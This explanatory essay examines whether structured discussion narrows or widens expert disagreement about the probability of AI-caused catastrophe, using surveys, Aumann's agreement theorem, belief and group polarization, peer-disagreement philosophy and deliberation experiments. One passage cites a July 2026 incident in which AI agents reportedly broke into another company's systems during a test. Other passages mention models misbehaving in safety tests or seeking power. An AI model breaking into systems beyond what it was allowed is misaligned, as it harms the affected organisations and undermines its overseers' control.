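# Whether deliberation narrows or widens expert disagreement about the risks of advanced AI

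## How far experts disagree and how to tell whether the gap has closed

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether advanced systems could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The most worried expect machines that outthink people and pursue aims nobody intended, while the least worried expect useful tools that people can keep correcting or switch off. Many on both sides estimate the probability of such an outcome, informally called "p(doom)", and their estimates range from near zero to near certainty.

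Experts on AI risk can read each other's papers and question each other's reasons, so one might expect their estimates to converge over time. Deliberation is a structured exchange of reasons, forecasts or both, after which people may revise their views. Whether it brings their estimates closer together depends a good deal on how one measures the distance between them and on what else happened during the exchange.

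### The spread of estimates in late 2026

In a November 2026 survey, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely AI was to cause "the downfall of humanity", defined as advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers university in Gothenburg gave the most pessimistic answers, between 60 and 80%, according to Omni's summary of the results, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group thought far too little is known to make any estimate.

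Public figures' estimates vary at least as widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, considers the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some experts describe the risk in words instead of numbers. Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken* reported that Fredrik Heintz, a professor of computer science at Linköping University, called the risk low but impossible to exclude, which could describe either 3% or 0.01%.

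Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the risk of extinction within ten years at over 50%. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.9% within a hundred years, unless humanity fundamentally changes course. The two figures could describe the same view of the world. If the risk were 50% in every decade, humanity would survive ten decades with a probability of 0.5^10, or roughly 0.1%, and the hundred-year risk would be about 99.9%. Neither man has claimed that the risk is constant, however. The Nordic survey fixed both the date and the outcome, and its answers still ranged from low to 80%, so mismatched questions can't explain the whole spread.

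### What a probability of extinction means

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. A figure such as 20% is therefore a subjective probability, which measures how strongly someone believes the catastrophe will happen. A person who gives that figure finds it about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, puts the chance at 10 to 20% and told CNN that anyone giving such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

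Experts can sometimes calculate the risk of something unprecedented. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts that before the first atomic test, the physicist Enrico Fermi made a mischievous bet on whether the blast would set the atmosphere alight. His colleague Hans Bethe had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. Bethe could work from known physics, but forecasters have no equivalent for the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet.

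Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable or they start to resemble religious ones. In the same article, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%. Khlaaf's objection has force against forecasts with no date attached, but a dated forecast can be checked when the date arrives. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extrapolated population growth and predicted that humanity would crush itself to death on Friday 13 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* reports that researchers held a conference in Vienna to mark the day.

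Von Foerster stated his conclusion as inevitable, so one Friday passing without incident refuted it, but a probability is harder to refute. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. The score separates good forecasters from bad ones over a few hundred questions, but a single question is weak evidence. Suppose one person gives a 70% chance that by 2050 humanity will be extinct or no longer in charge, another gives 2%, and humanity is then alive and in charge. This outcome favours the second person by only about three to one, because they had given it a 98% chance and the first had given it 30%, even though their penalties of 0.0004 and 0.49 differ far more. If the catastrophe had happened, there might be nobody left to score the forecasts. The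 Vienna conference also debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it, in which case a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collects forecasts about AI that can later be checked. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the institute gathers them from experts, practised forecasters and the public, then tracks their accuracy. The results can show who understands the near-term course of AI, but they cannot confirm that the same people also judge the risk of extinction well.

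### Who counts as an expert

AI researchers know the systems, but few have trained in forecasting. Safety researchers, who study how such systems could go wrong, know the arguments best, though presumably many chose the field because they already found those arguments convincing. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, but they may know little about AI when they begin.

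The size of the disagreement depends on which experts are asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students on how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten respondents (9%) were safety researchers, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme, so the survey gives a very rough estimate of the gap. Superforecasters were more optimistic than AI experts in research that The Economist covered in 2023.

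Surveys of AI researchers can mislead because those who reply may differ from those who don't. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% risk of human extinction. Gunther (2023), in *Nej, varannan AI-forskare anser INTE att det är 10 procents risk*, checked the survey behind the claim. Of the 4,271 people invited, 738 replied and 162 answered the relevant question. Ninety gave a risk of 10% or more, which is over half of those who answered and about 2% of those invited. Gunther suspects that worried researchers were keener to respond, which is plausible, though nobody knows what the others would have said. Thomas Dietterich, a sceptic and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a later round after reading the questions because he thought they presupposed the danger,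 according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A University College London team surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that the existential threat doesn't much concern them, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

A group's figures can move during deliberation without anyone changing their mind. If the five most worried members of a panel skip the second round, the average falls. If a sceptic at 1% decides after a discussion that no estimate is possible, as some of the Nordic experts did from the start, their figure drops out of the calculation and the remaining panel looks more united.

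### Arguments, other people's numbers and news

When estimates do shift, at least three things could be responsible, and discussions of the subject tend to run them together.

Experts' estimates of the risk can change for three reasons. The first is that they hear an argument they hadn't considered, or a reply to one they had relied on. The second is that they see other people's estimates. Someone at 10% who learns that respected colleagues say 40% may raise their estimate slightly without hearing any argument, either out of sensible modesty or because they dislike standing out. The third is that events provide new evidence, which also reaches people who haven't discussed the risk with anyone.

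In practice, arguments and new evidence arrive together. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes rethinking the question. He had long known that many very intelligent people were more worried than he was. He then read the arguments, including the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the same months he learned the more disturbing details of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He now takes the danger more seriously, though he remains far too uncertain to defend a particular position. It would be hard for anyone, probably including him, to say how much of the change came from the book and how much from the break-in.

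Gowers also has a useful way of sorting arguments into layers. The first layer holds the objections that occur to everyone at first, the second holds the standard replies, the third holds the replies to those, and so on. Two people arguing from different layers can talk for hours without making progress. Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025 that was never released, and he suspects one reason was that he had offered little beyond the first layer. A conversation like this may change no one's mind, but that would be little evidence of what happens when both people know the replies.

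Formal studies also combine different influences on experts' views. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see their peers' reasoning and then revise. If they also see the group's ratings, a later shift could come from the reasoning or the ratings.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose one person puts the risk from advanced AI at 40% and another puts it at 10%. After a month of discussion, the first says 30% and the second says 5%. Whether they have moved closer depends on the measure, because the gap between their estimates fell from 30 to 25 percentage points while the ratio rose from 4 to 6.

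The simplest measure of the gap is the difference in percentage points, which falls from 30 (40% minus 10%) to 25 (30% minus 5%). The ratio of the higher estimate to the lower rises from 4 to 6. The third measure is the difference in log-odds. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or ln(p/(1−p)). The earlier estimates have log-odds of ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197, a gap of 1.79. The later estimates have log-odds of −0.847 and −2.944, a gap of 2.10.

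| Measure | Gap at 40% and 10% | Gap at 30% and 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 25 | Narrower |
| Ratio | 4 | 6 | Wider |
| Log-odds | 1.79 | 2.10 | Wider |

No single measure is right for every purpose. Percentage points suit decisions about what to do, because a one-point change in risk means the same change in expected loss at any starting level. Gowers notes that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. This is true whether the risk starts at 40% or 1%.

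Log-odds suit questions about evidence. Suppose one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 40% and another at 10%. Both see a reassuring test result, and both judge it half as probable if catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each should halve their odds, which takes the first person to 25% and the second to about 5.3%. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to just under 20, so in a study that reported only points, about a third of the disagreement would appear to have gone. The log-odds gap stays at 1.79, which seems the better description, because the two agreed about the test from the beginning and still differ about everything else as much as before.

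Each measure can mislead in some cases. Yampolskiy's estimate appears as 99% in Field and as 99.99% in Axios. The ratio of these figures is barely above 1, though the first implies a chance of survival 100 times as high as the second. Log-odds reflect that difference (the gap is 4.6) but magnify small changes near zero, where a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. An answer of exactly zero has no finite log-odds.

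The spread of answers within each group also matters. Researchers often report the median, or middle answer, and sometimes the interquartile range, the width of the band containing the middle half of the answers. A few very high answers can pull the mean well above the median. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 18.3% and a median of 10% in the survey by the research group AI Impacts from late 2024. Two groups' medians can also move closer together while individual answers spread further apart. For example, worried experts might start at 30, 40 and 50% and doubters at 5, 10 and 15%. After a discussion, the worried might be at 5, 35 and 65% and the doubters at 1, 12 and 40%. The gap between the medians would have shrunk from 30 percentage points to 23, while the distance between the highest and lowest answers would have grown from 45 points to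 64.

### Separating the discussion from the news

According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his risk estimate had risen from about 20% to above 80% in two years. If he had spent those years in a discussion group, its organisers might have credited the group with the change. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, and many people revised their views of AI without joining such a group. A project that ran from June to September 2026 would have the same difficulty separating the effect of discussion from that of the Hugging Face incident.

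The remedy is a comparison group of similar people who give estimates at the same times but don't join the discussion. Suppose the gap among the discussants falls from 30 points to 25. If it falls from 30 to 27 in the comparison group, the discussion probably accounts for about two of the five points. If it falls to 22 in the comparison group, the discussion seems to have kept the gap wider than it would otherwise have been. Ideally the researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that those most eager to talk don't all end up in the same group.

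A comparison group also guards against mistaking regression to the mean for persuasion. People's answers vary from day to day. If organisers pick participants for their extreme estimates, as those of a 2023 project with worried experts and skeptics did, some participants will have given estimates that were more extreme than usual for them. Their second answers will tend to be closer to the middle whatever happens in between.

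Field used a version of this design. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk, read a short text and rated the statements again. Field randomly assigned them to read either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article on AI that did not discuss existential risk. The article group shows how much people's ratings shift merely because they are asked twice. Participants talked to no one, so the experiment can isolate the effect of reading an argument, but measuring the effect of conversation would need a further comparison.

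Even a clean result of this sort would be about agreement, not accuracy. If two people at 40% and 10% both settle on 25%, they may have pooled what they know, or each may have deferred to the other. Estimates can also become more accurate while moving apart. Suppose the person at 10% drops to 2% while the other stays at 40%, and no catastrophe occurs. The gap has grown on all three measures, but the pair's average Brier score is slightly better than if neither had moved.

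## What theories of reasoning predict when informed people exchange arguments

Game theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, if one expert puts the risk at 40%, another puts it at 10% and each learns the other's figure, they should end up with the same number. These conditions are strict, and people who study AI risk don't meet all of them. Other theories predict that the gap will last or even grow, but only some of them assume that anybody reasons badly.

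### The case for agreement

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same priors cannot have different posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge between them. A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing a given piece of evidence, and a posterior is the one they assign afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors, and trust each other, meet this condition.

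People with different information can come to agree by telling each other their estimates. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and now gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of landing heads. The other gets tails and gives it a 1/3 chance. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

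The proof starts from what the two people commonly know. The first person could have received any of several different private clues consistent with that knowledge. Their estimate must be the same number, q1, for every such clue, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability of the event given only the common knowledge is a weighted average of these identical estimates, so it is also q1. By the same reasoning, that probability equals the second person's estimate, q2, so q1 and q2 are equal.

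This argument does not require people to give reasons for their opinions. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how the two people in Aumann's theorem can reach agreement. If each could have received only a finite number of different clues, and they take turns announcing their estimates and revising them after each announcement, they will eventually reach the same estimate. Their estimates may show no sign of converging until the last step.

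A small example from Aumann's paper shows how this can happen. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities, numbered 1 to 4, and the event in question happens under 1 and 4. Anna learns whether the truth is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Ben learns only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of clue the other gets. The truth is 1, so Anna says the event has a 50% chance, and Ben, who has ruled out only 4, says one third. Ben learns nothing from Anna's figure, since she would have said 50% with either clue. Ben's figure implies that the truth isn't 4, which Anna already knew, so she says 50% again. Ben can now rule out 3, because if the truth were 3, Anna would have worked that out from his figure and dropped to zero. He moves to 50%.

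Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that one can construct cases where people repeat the same conflicting estimates for any chosen number of rounds before they agree. In such a case, someone who measured the gap after one round would wrongly conclude that the exchange had failed.

Two people can also agree on a probability that doesn't reflect everything they know between them. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Anna sees one and Ben sees the other, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 50%, and repeating their estimates teaches them nothing, though they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in their model, where exchanging estimates almost always leads to the same probability as sharing all the information. Still, these cases are a reason for studies of experts to collect arguments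 as well as ratings.

### Which conditions fail for real experts

The common prior is the hardest condition to defend. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because many people respect each other's opinions and still disagree heartily.

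People have no obvious way to choose a prior for a catastrophe caused by AI. One person might start from the fact that no past technology has wiped out humanity, and another from the thought that humans dominate other species largely because they are more intelligent. If their starting points differ because they have different information, they can share it in conversation. Aumann thought that reconciling estimates, as the Delphi method tries to do, makes sense in that case but not if people simply have different innate priors.

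Experts also need to trust each other's reasoning. Aumann pointed out that even people who admire each other may suspect each other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already thought. An expert who is worried about AI can suspect a sceptic of doing this, while the sceptic suspects the worried expert of falling for a vivid story. If each discounts the other's estimate for such reasons, they can keep disagreeing however many times they announce their estimates.

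An estimate alone also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose each person in the coin story tosses four times instead of once. One gets three heads and a tail, the other three tails and a head, and their estimates are still 2/3 and 1/3. Since neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may reasonably give more weight to their own. By Aumann's theorem they would still agree after enough rounds, but only by calculating at each step what the other's latest estimate implies about the number of tosses. It's hard to imagine anyone doing this for a question as complicated as AI risk.

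Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, share the doubts about identical priors and add that making people's honest estimates common knowledge can be difficult. They also observe that people often still disagree about whether to go ahead with a project after everyone has been thoroughly briefed and has had the chance to deliberate together.

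### How one report can push two people apart

Two people's beliefs can move further apart after they receive the same evidence, which psychologists call belief polarization. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that this can happen even when both people reason correctly by Bayes' rule, if their priors differ, although many have treated it as plainly irrational.

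Suppose Anna puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 5%. Both read a report that an AI model misbehaved in a safety test. Anna thinks a fault found in one test will probably appear in other situations, so she considers the report twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. Ben thinks companies fix the faults they find early, so he considers the report half as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. Their likelihood ratios are therefore 2 and 0.5, and each person multiplies their odds of a catastrophe by their own ratio.

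| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the report | 20% | 5% |
| Odds before | 0.25 | 0.053 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 0.5 |
| Odds after | 0.5 | 0.026 |
| Estimate after the report | 33% | 2.6% |

The gap between Anna and Ben grows from 15 percentage points to 31. The ratio of their estimates rises from 4 to 13, and the difference in log-odds rises from 1.56 to 2.94. If Ben had accepted Anna's likelihood ratio of 2, his estimate would have risen to 9.5% and the gap would still have grown to 24 points. Their different readings of the report therefore explain all of the growth in log-odds but only part of the growth in percentage points.

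Jern and colleagues use a chess game to explain how the same evidence can move people's beliefs in opposite directions. Two spectators glance at an unfinished game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white. Jern and colleagues proved that two people must change their beliefs in the same direction if the evidence depends only on the hypothesis and they agree on how it does. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions when another factor affects what the evidence means and they disagree about that factor.

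For Anna and Ben, the further factor is whether faults found in tests persist in later use. Suppose they agree that, if faults persist, such a report has a 60% chance of appearing when a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. They also agree that if companies fix the faults they find, these chances are reversed, because thorough testing turns up faults and prevents disasters. They disagree about the test only because Anna thinks there is a 5 in 6 chance that faults persist, while Ben thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance. For Anna, the report therefore has a 53% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming (5/6 of 60% plus 1/6 of 20%) and a 27% chance if not, which gives her ratio of 2. For Ben, the two percentages are reversed.

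So Anna and Ben would gain little from discussing the report, since they agree on what it contains. They would gain more from discussing what happens to faults after a company finds them. If both became certain that faults persist, both would use a ratio of 3, and their estimates would be 43% and 14%. The gap would still be large in percentage points, but in log-odds it would return to 1.56, where it started.

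To test whether divergence requires carefully chosen probabilities, Jern and colleagues drew them at random, 20,000 times for each version of their model. Simulated pairs moved apart in between 5% and 12% of the trials, so divergence is uncommon but doesn't require carefully chosen probabilities. They also ran an experiment in which 417 people diagnosed an imaginary patient from a chart of how common four diseases were and two contradictory test results. For some participants, Bayes' rule implied that the contradiction should make them more certain of their first diagnosis. When the researchers also asked them which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition where the results should have made no difference. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. Jern and colleagues claim only "qualified support"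 for their account, which seems right.

This account justifies divergence only within limits. A Bayesian's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later (the martingale property), so Anna can't expect her worry to rise whatever happens. In the example above, if the test had produced no such report, her estimate should have fallen to about 14% and Ben's should have risen to about 8%, bringing them closer. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green. An expert would be making the same mistake if they became more worried after every bad test result and also after every clean one, on the grounds that the model must be hiding something.

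People can often predict which way their opinions will shift, for example after joining a political community. For this reason, the philosopher Kevin Dorst considers the usual rational accounts of polarization incomplete in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. In *Rational Polarization*, he argues that even predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we give up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

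An experiment on nuclear power produced a disagreement much like Anna and Ben's. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it wasn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and taken the containment as proof that the safeguards worked, while opponents took any breakdown as a bad sign. Either reading could be reasonable, but Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks.

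### When people judge evidence by what they already believe

People may also move further apart after seeing the same evidence because they judge it by whether it supports what they already believe. In the best-known experiment on belief polarization, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. After reading both, supporters believed more strongly in deterrence and opponents believed in it less. Participants rated the study they agreed with as better conducted and more convincing, and in written comments they focused on the flaws of the other one. Lord and his colleagues called this biased assimilation.

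They objected that participants let their beliefs decide which study to discount, then treated the remaining evidence as new support for those beliefs. They didn't object to people being stricter with a surprising result. Most people, for example, would want better evidence for a herbal cure for cancer than for a new antibiotic.

Jern and colleagues reply that even this can be legitimate. If two medical tests contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a doctor has good reason to suspect the one that points to a very rare disease. The other test then supports the original diagnosis. The doctor would become overconfident only by discarding the suspect result entirely instead of leaving some chance that it was right. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants in 1979 reasoned this way, only that the results can't rule it out. Biased assimilation and Bayesian theories therefore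 predict that people's estimates will change in much the same way, and telling the theories apart requires knowing what people assumed about the evidence.

Later studies raise doubts about how often people polarize like this. John McHoskey gave people arguments for and against a conspiracy in the Kennedy assassination, and only those who started with strong views moved apart. Charles Taber and colleagues found the same across eight political issues. Geoffrey Munro and Peter Ditto found that mixed evidence made participants diverge in their general attitudes toward gay people but not in their factual beliefs. In 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three survey experiments in which contrary information produced no backlash.

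Lord and his colleagues also used a weak measure. They asked people how much their views had changed, and someone who feels more convinced after an argument may report a shift even if their estimate is the same as before. Studies that record people's probabilities before and after the argument avoid this problem.

Biased assimilation could still matter among AI experts, since many have strong views and some have defended them in public for years. Group loyalty can also motivate them to reject unwelcome evidence, which psychologists call identity-protective reasoning. But the evidence doesn't support expecting experts to become more entrenched whenever they hear opposing arguments.

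### What happens in like-minded groups

Experts probably spend more time talking to colleagues who agree with them than to those who don't. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. This differs from belief polarization, in which two people move apart, but groups with opposing views will also move apart if each becomes more extreme.

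Sunstein gave two main explanations for why like-minded groups become more extreme after discussion. One is that the group has a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose five worried researchers each know three reasons for alarm and one for reassurance. If the alarming reasons are all different but everyone has the same reassuring one, each researcher can leave the meeting with fifteen reasons for alarm and only one for reassurance. They can become more alarmed even if their only error is forgetting that a group of sceptics would have produced the opposite list. The other explanation is social comparison. People who like to think of themselves as more worried than average, or more level-headed, may discover that the rest of the group is too, and adjust their position to keep their standing.

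Sunstein later tested the idea with David Schkade and Reid Hastie in Colorado, where groups of liberals and groups of conservatives discussed political issues separately. Both sides became more extreme, and opinions within each side became more uniform. A researcher who studied only one side would have reported that deliberation narrowed disagreement, even though the two sides had moved further apart.

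Group polarization could explain part of the gap that Field found between safety researchers and people in industry, if each group mostly discusses AI risk among themselves. But people's views on AI risk could also influence which field they choose, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. If a deliberation includes private meetings of each side, those meetings may undo some of what the joint meetings achieve.

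### Why people may reason better with opponents

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. According to their argumentative theory, people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments for their own side, because they can usually wait for someone to object before putting in more effort. They are more demanding when they judge other people's arguments, because accepting a bad one could harm them. People should therefore reason much better with opponents than alone or among friends, where they pile up weak reasons for what they already think.

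Mercier and three colleagues tested the laziness claim in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave their arguments, then judged what they thought were other people's arguments, one of which was really their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it had led to a wrong answer.

Groups also do far better than individuals on some logic puzzles. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of individuals solved it, compared with 75% of groups. Once somebody in a group finds the answer, they can usually show the others why it is right.

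Puzzles of this kind are a favourable case for the theory because a good argument settles them. A good argument that AI systems will seek power, or that companies will notice and stop them in time, can still leave a lot of room for judgement. The theory also implies that the effect of an exchange depends heavily on whether people have already heard the best objections. An exchange could change many minds if both sides are working from what Gowers calls the first layer of arguments, but it might do very little if they know all the standard replies. On balance, the theory gives reason to expect mixed groups to narrow their differences on specific points that somebody can demonstrate, but much less reason to expect this for the overall probability of catastrophe.

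### How far to move toward an equal

Suppose two experts have read the same papers, heard each other's best arguments and still disagree. Philosophers dispute what the two experts should do next if they are peers, meaning equally well informed and equally good at judging such questions.

In 2007, David Christensen described two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argued that because they saw the same bill and are equally reliable at arithmetic, each should become much less confident in their own answer. Adam Elga defended a general version of this view the same year, arguing that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. Before the disagreement, each friend would have expected the other to be right in about half of such cases, and learning that they disagree gives neither a reason to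 think they are the one who is right this time.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence on AI risk supports an estimate of 10%. One expert reads it correctly and says 10%, and another misreads it and says 40%. If they split the difference, both end up at 25%, although the evidence still supports 10%. Kelly thinks the expert who reasoned well is justified in staying closer to 10%, though in later work he allows that a peer's opinion also counts as some evidence. But the expert who misread the evidence feels just as sure of having read it correctly, so even if Kelly is right about which of them is justified, neither can easily use his view to find out.

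The advice to split the difference is also ambiguous, because the midpoint depends on the scale. For experts whose estimates are 50% and 0.1%, the midpoint is about 25% in percentage points but about 3% in log-odds. A sceptic who accepts the principle could still object strongly to moving from 0.1% to 25%.

In practice, experts on AI risk will often deny that their opponents are peers. Elga discusses two friends who disagree about abortion and about many connected moral and factual questions. Each therefore already considers the other less likely to be right, and Elga thinks neither has to give the other's opinion equal weight. Worried and sceptical AI experts are in a similar position if they disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether systems will have goals of their own and how companies will respond to warnings. In that case, Elga's rule requires only fairly small concessions, although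 it seems to require large ones.

Christensen thinks people need reasons independent of the dispute before they dismiss an opponent. For AI risk, those reasons favor different groups, since superforecasters have better records of prediction and safety researchers know the subject better. On Kelly's view, uncertainty about who is a peer matters less, because what someone should believe depends heavily on the original evidence. An expert with a sound case can justifiably keep their view, although an expert with an unsound case will probably keep theirs too.

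Experts could also give an opponent's estimate some weight, but less than their own. If experts at 40% and 10% each give the other's estimate a quarter of the weight, they move to 32.5% and 17.5%, and the gap halves. In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model of opinion change, people repeat this kind of averaging, and the two experts would eventually meet at 25%. But repeating it is hard to justify when no new information arrives, because each revised estimate already includes the other person's first one. In Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's later model, each person also keeps a lasting attachment to their starting opinion, so some of the gap remains however long they talk.

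### Results from large organised discussions

Experiments on deliberation show no general tendency toward more or less polarization. According to *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 review of 80 papers found that about as many reported more polarization as reported less.

Goyal and colleagues suggest this is partly because researchers usually look only at the spread of opinions. They analysed two large online events, held with Meta, in which members of the public discussed policies for virtual worlds in 2022 and for generative AI in 2023. The organisers randomly assigned some people to read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question expert panels. A control group only answered the same surveys twice. Participants gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 10.

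In 2022 the variance of opinions rose on 28 of 71 questions among the people who deliberated, but on only 2 in the control group. The median change in variance was -4.0% for those who deliberated and -6.8% for the control group. In 2023 it was -9.3% for those who deliberated and -5.8% for the control group. Answering the questions a second time without deliberating therefore made opinions more uniform, and on the typical question in 2022 deliberation seems to have kept opinions further apart than they would otherwise have been.

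Goyal and colleagues also measured opinion mixing, or how much people change places in the ranking from least to most supportive. If everyone moves halfway toward the average, the spread shrinks but nobody changes places. If some supporters and sceptics switch sides, opinions can mix a lot without changing the spread. Participants who deliberated changed places more than the control group on 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023.

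The effect was consistent but small. Judging by the 2022 rank correlations, about 38% of pairs of participants swapped order on a typical question after deliberating, compared with 35% in the control group. Goyal and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that people reconsidered their views. It could also mean that discussion made some people's answers less stable, which is harder to rule out with only two surveys.

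Goyal and colleagues had a language model classify 6,232 statements from transcripts of a third event, held in 116 small groups organised with American colleges. Groups moved further toward a proposal when members expressed more support for it, and the link was stronger when speakers backed up their points. The link also held for people who had said nothing about that proposal. New arguments made no detectable difference. The stronger link with backed-up points fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people can recognise a well-supported argument, but statements counted as well-supported if they simply contained examples or anecdotes. The event had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of proposals they were already coming to support.

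The participants were members of the public giving opinions about policies, and most had probably thought less about those policies than AI experts have about catastrophe. Experts with settled views might switch positions less often. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that mixed groups always converge, and the theories taken together also suggest that they don't.

| Theory | Mixed group | Like-minded group |
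|---|---|---|
| Agreement theorem | Estimates become equal if people share priors and trust each other | Estimates become equal under the same conditions |
| Bayesian belief polarization | The gap can grow if people interpret the evidence differently | Members who interpret it the same way move in the same direction |
| Biased assimilation | The gap grows after mixed evidence, mainly among people with strong views | Members become more confident in the view they share |
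| Group polarization | Arguments from both sides limit movement to the extremes | Members agree more, and their average becomes more extreme |
| Argumentative theory | The gap shrinks where someone can demonstrate the better argument | Weak arguments go unchallenged and views harden |
| Equal weight for peers (Elga, Christensen) | The gap should shrink between people who accept each other as peers | Members should move toward their average |
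| Priority for the evidence (Kelly) | Whoever misjudged the evidence should move most | Members should move only as far as the evidence supports |

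## The 2022 tournament in which experts and forecasters tried to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast the chances of various global disasters, tried to change each other's minds, and could earn money for arguing well. The institute recruited about half of them for their knowledge of a particular danger and the other half for their record as superforecasters. At the end, the median AI expert's estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the median superforecaster's.

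### Who took part and how it worked

The tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Its full report lists 32 experts in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate change and 15 in long-run risks generally. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two totals, though her own table lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI.

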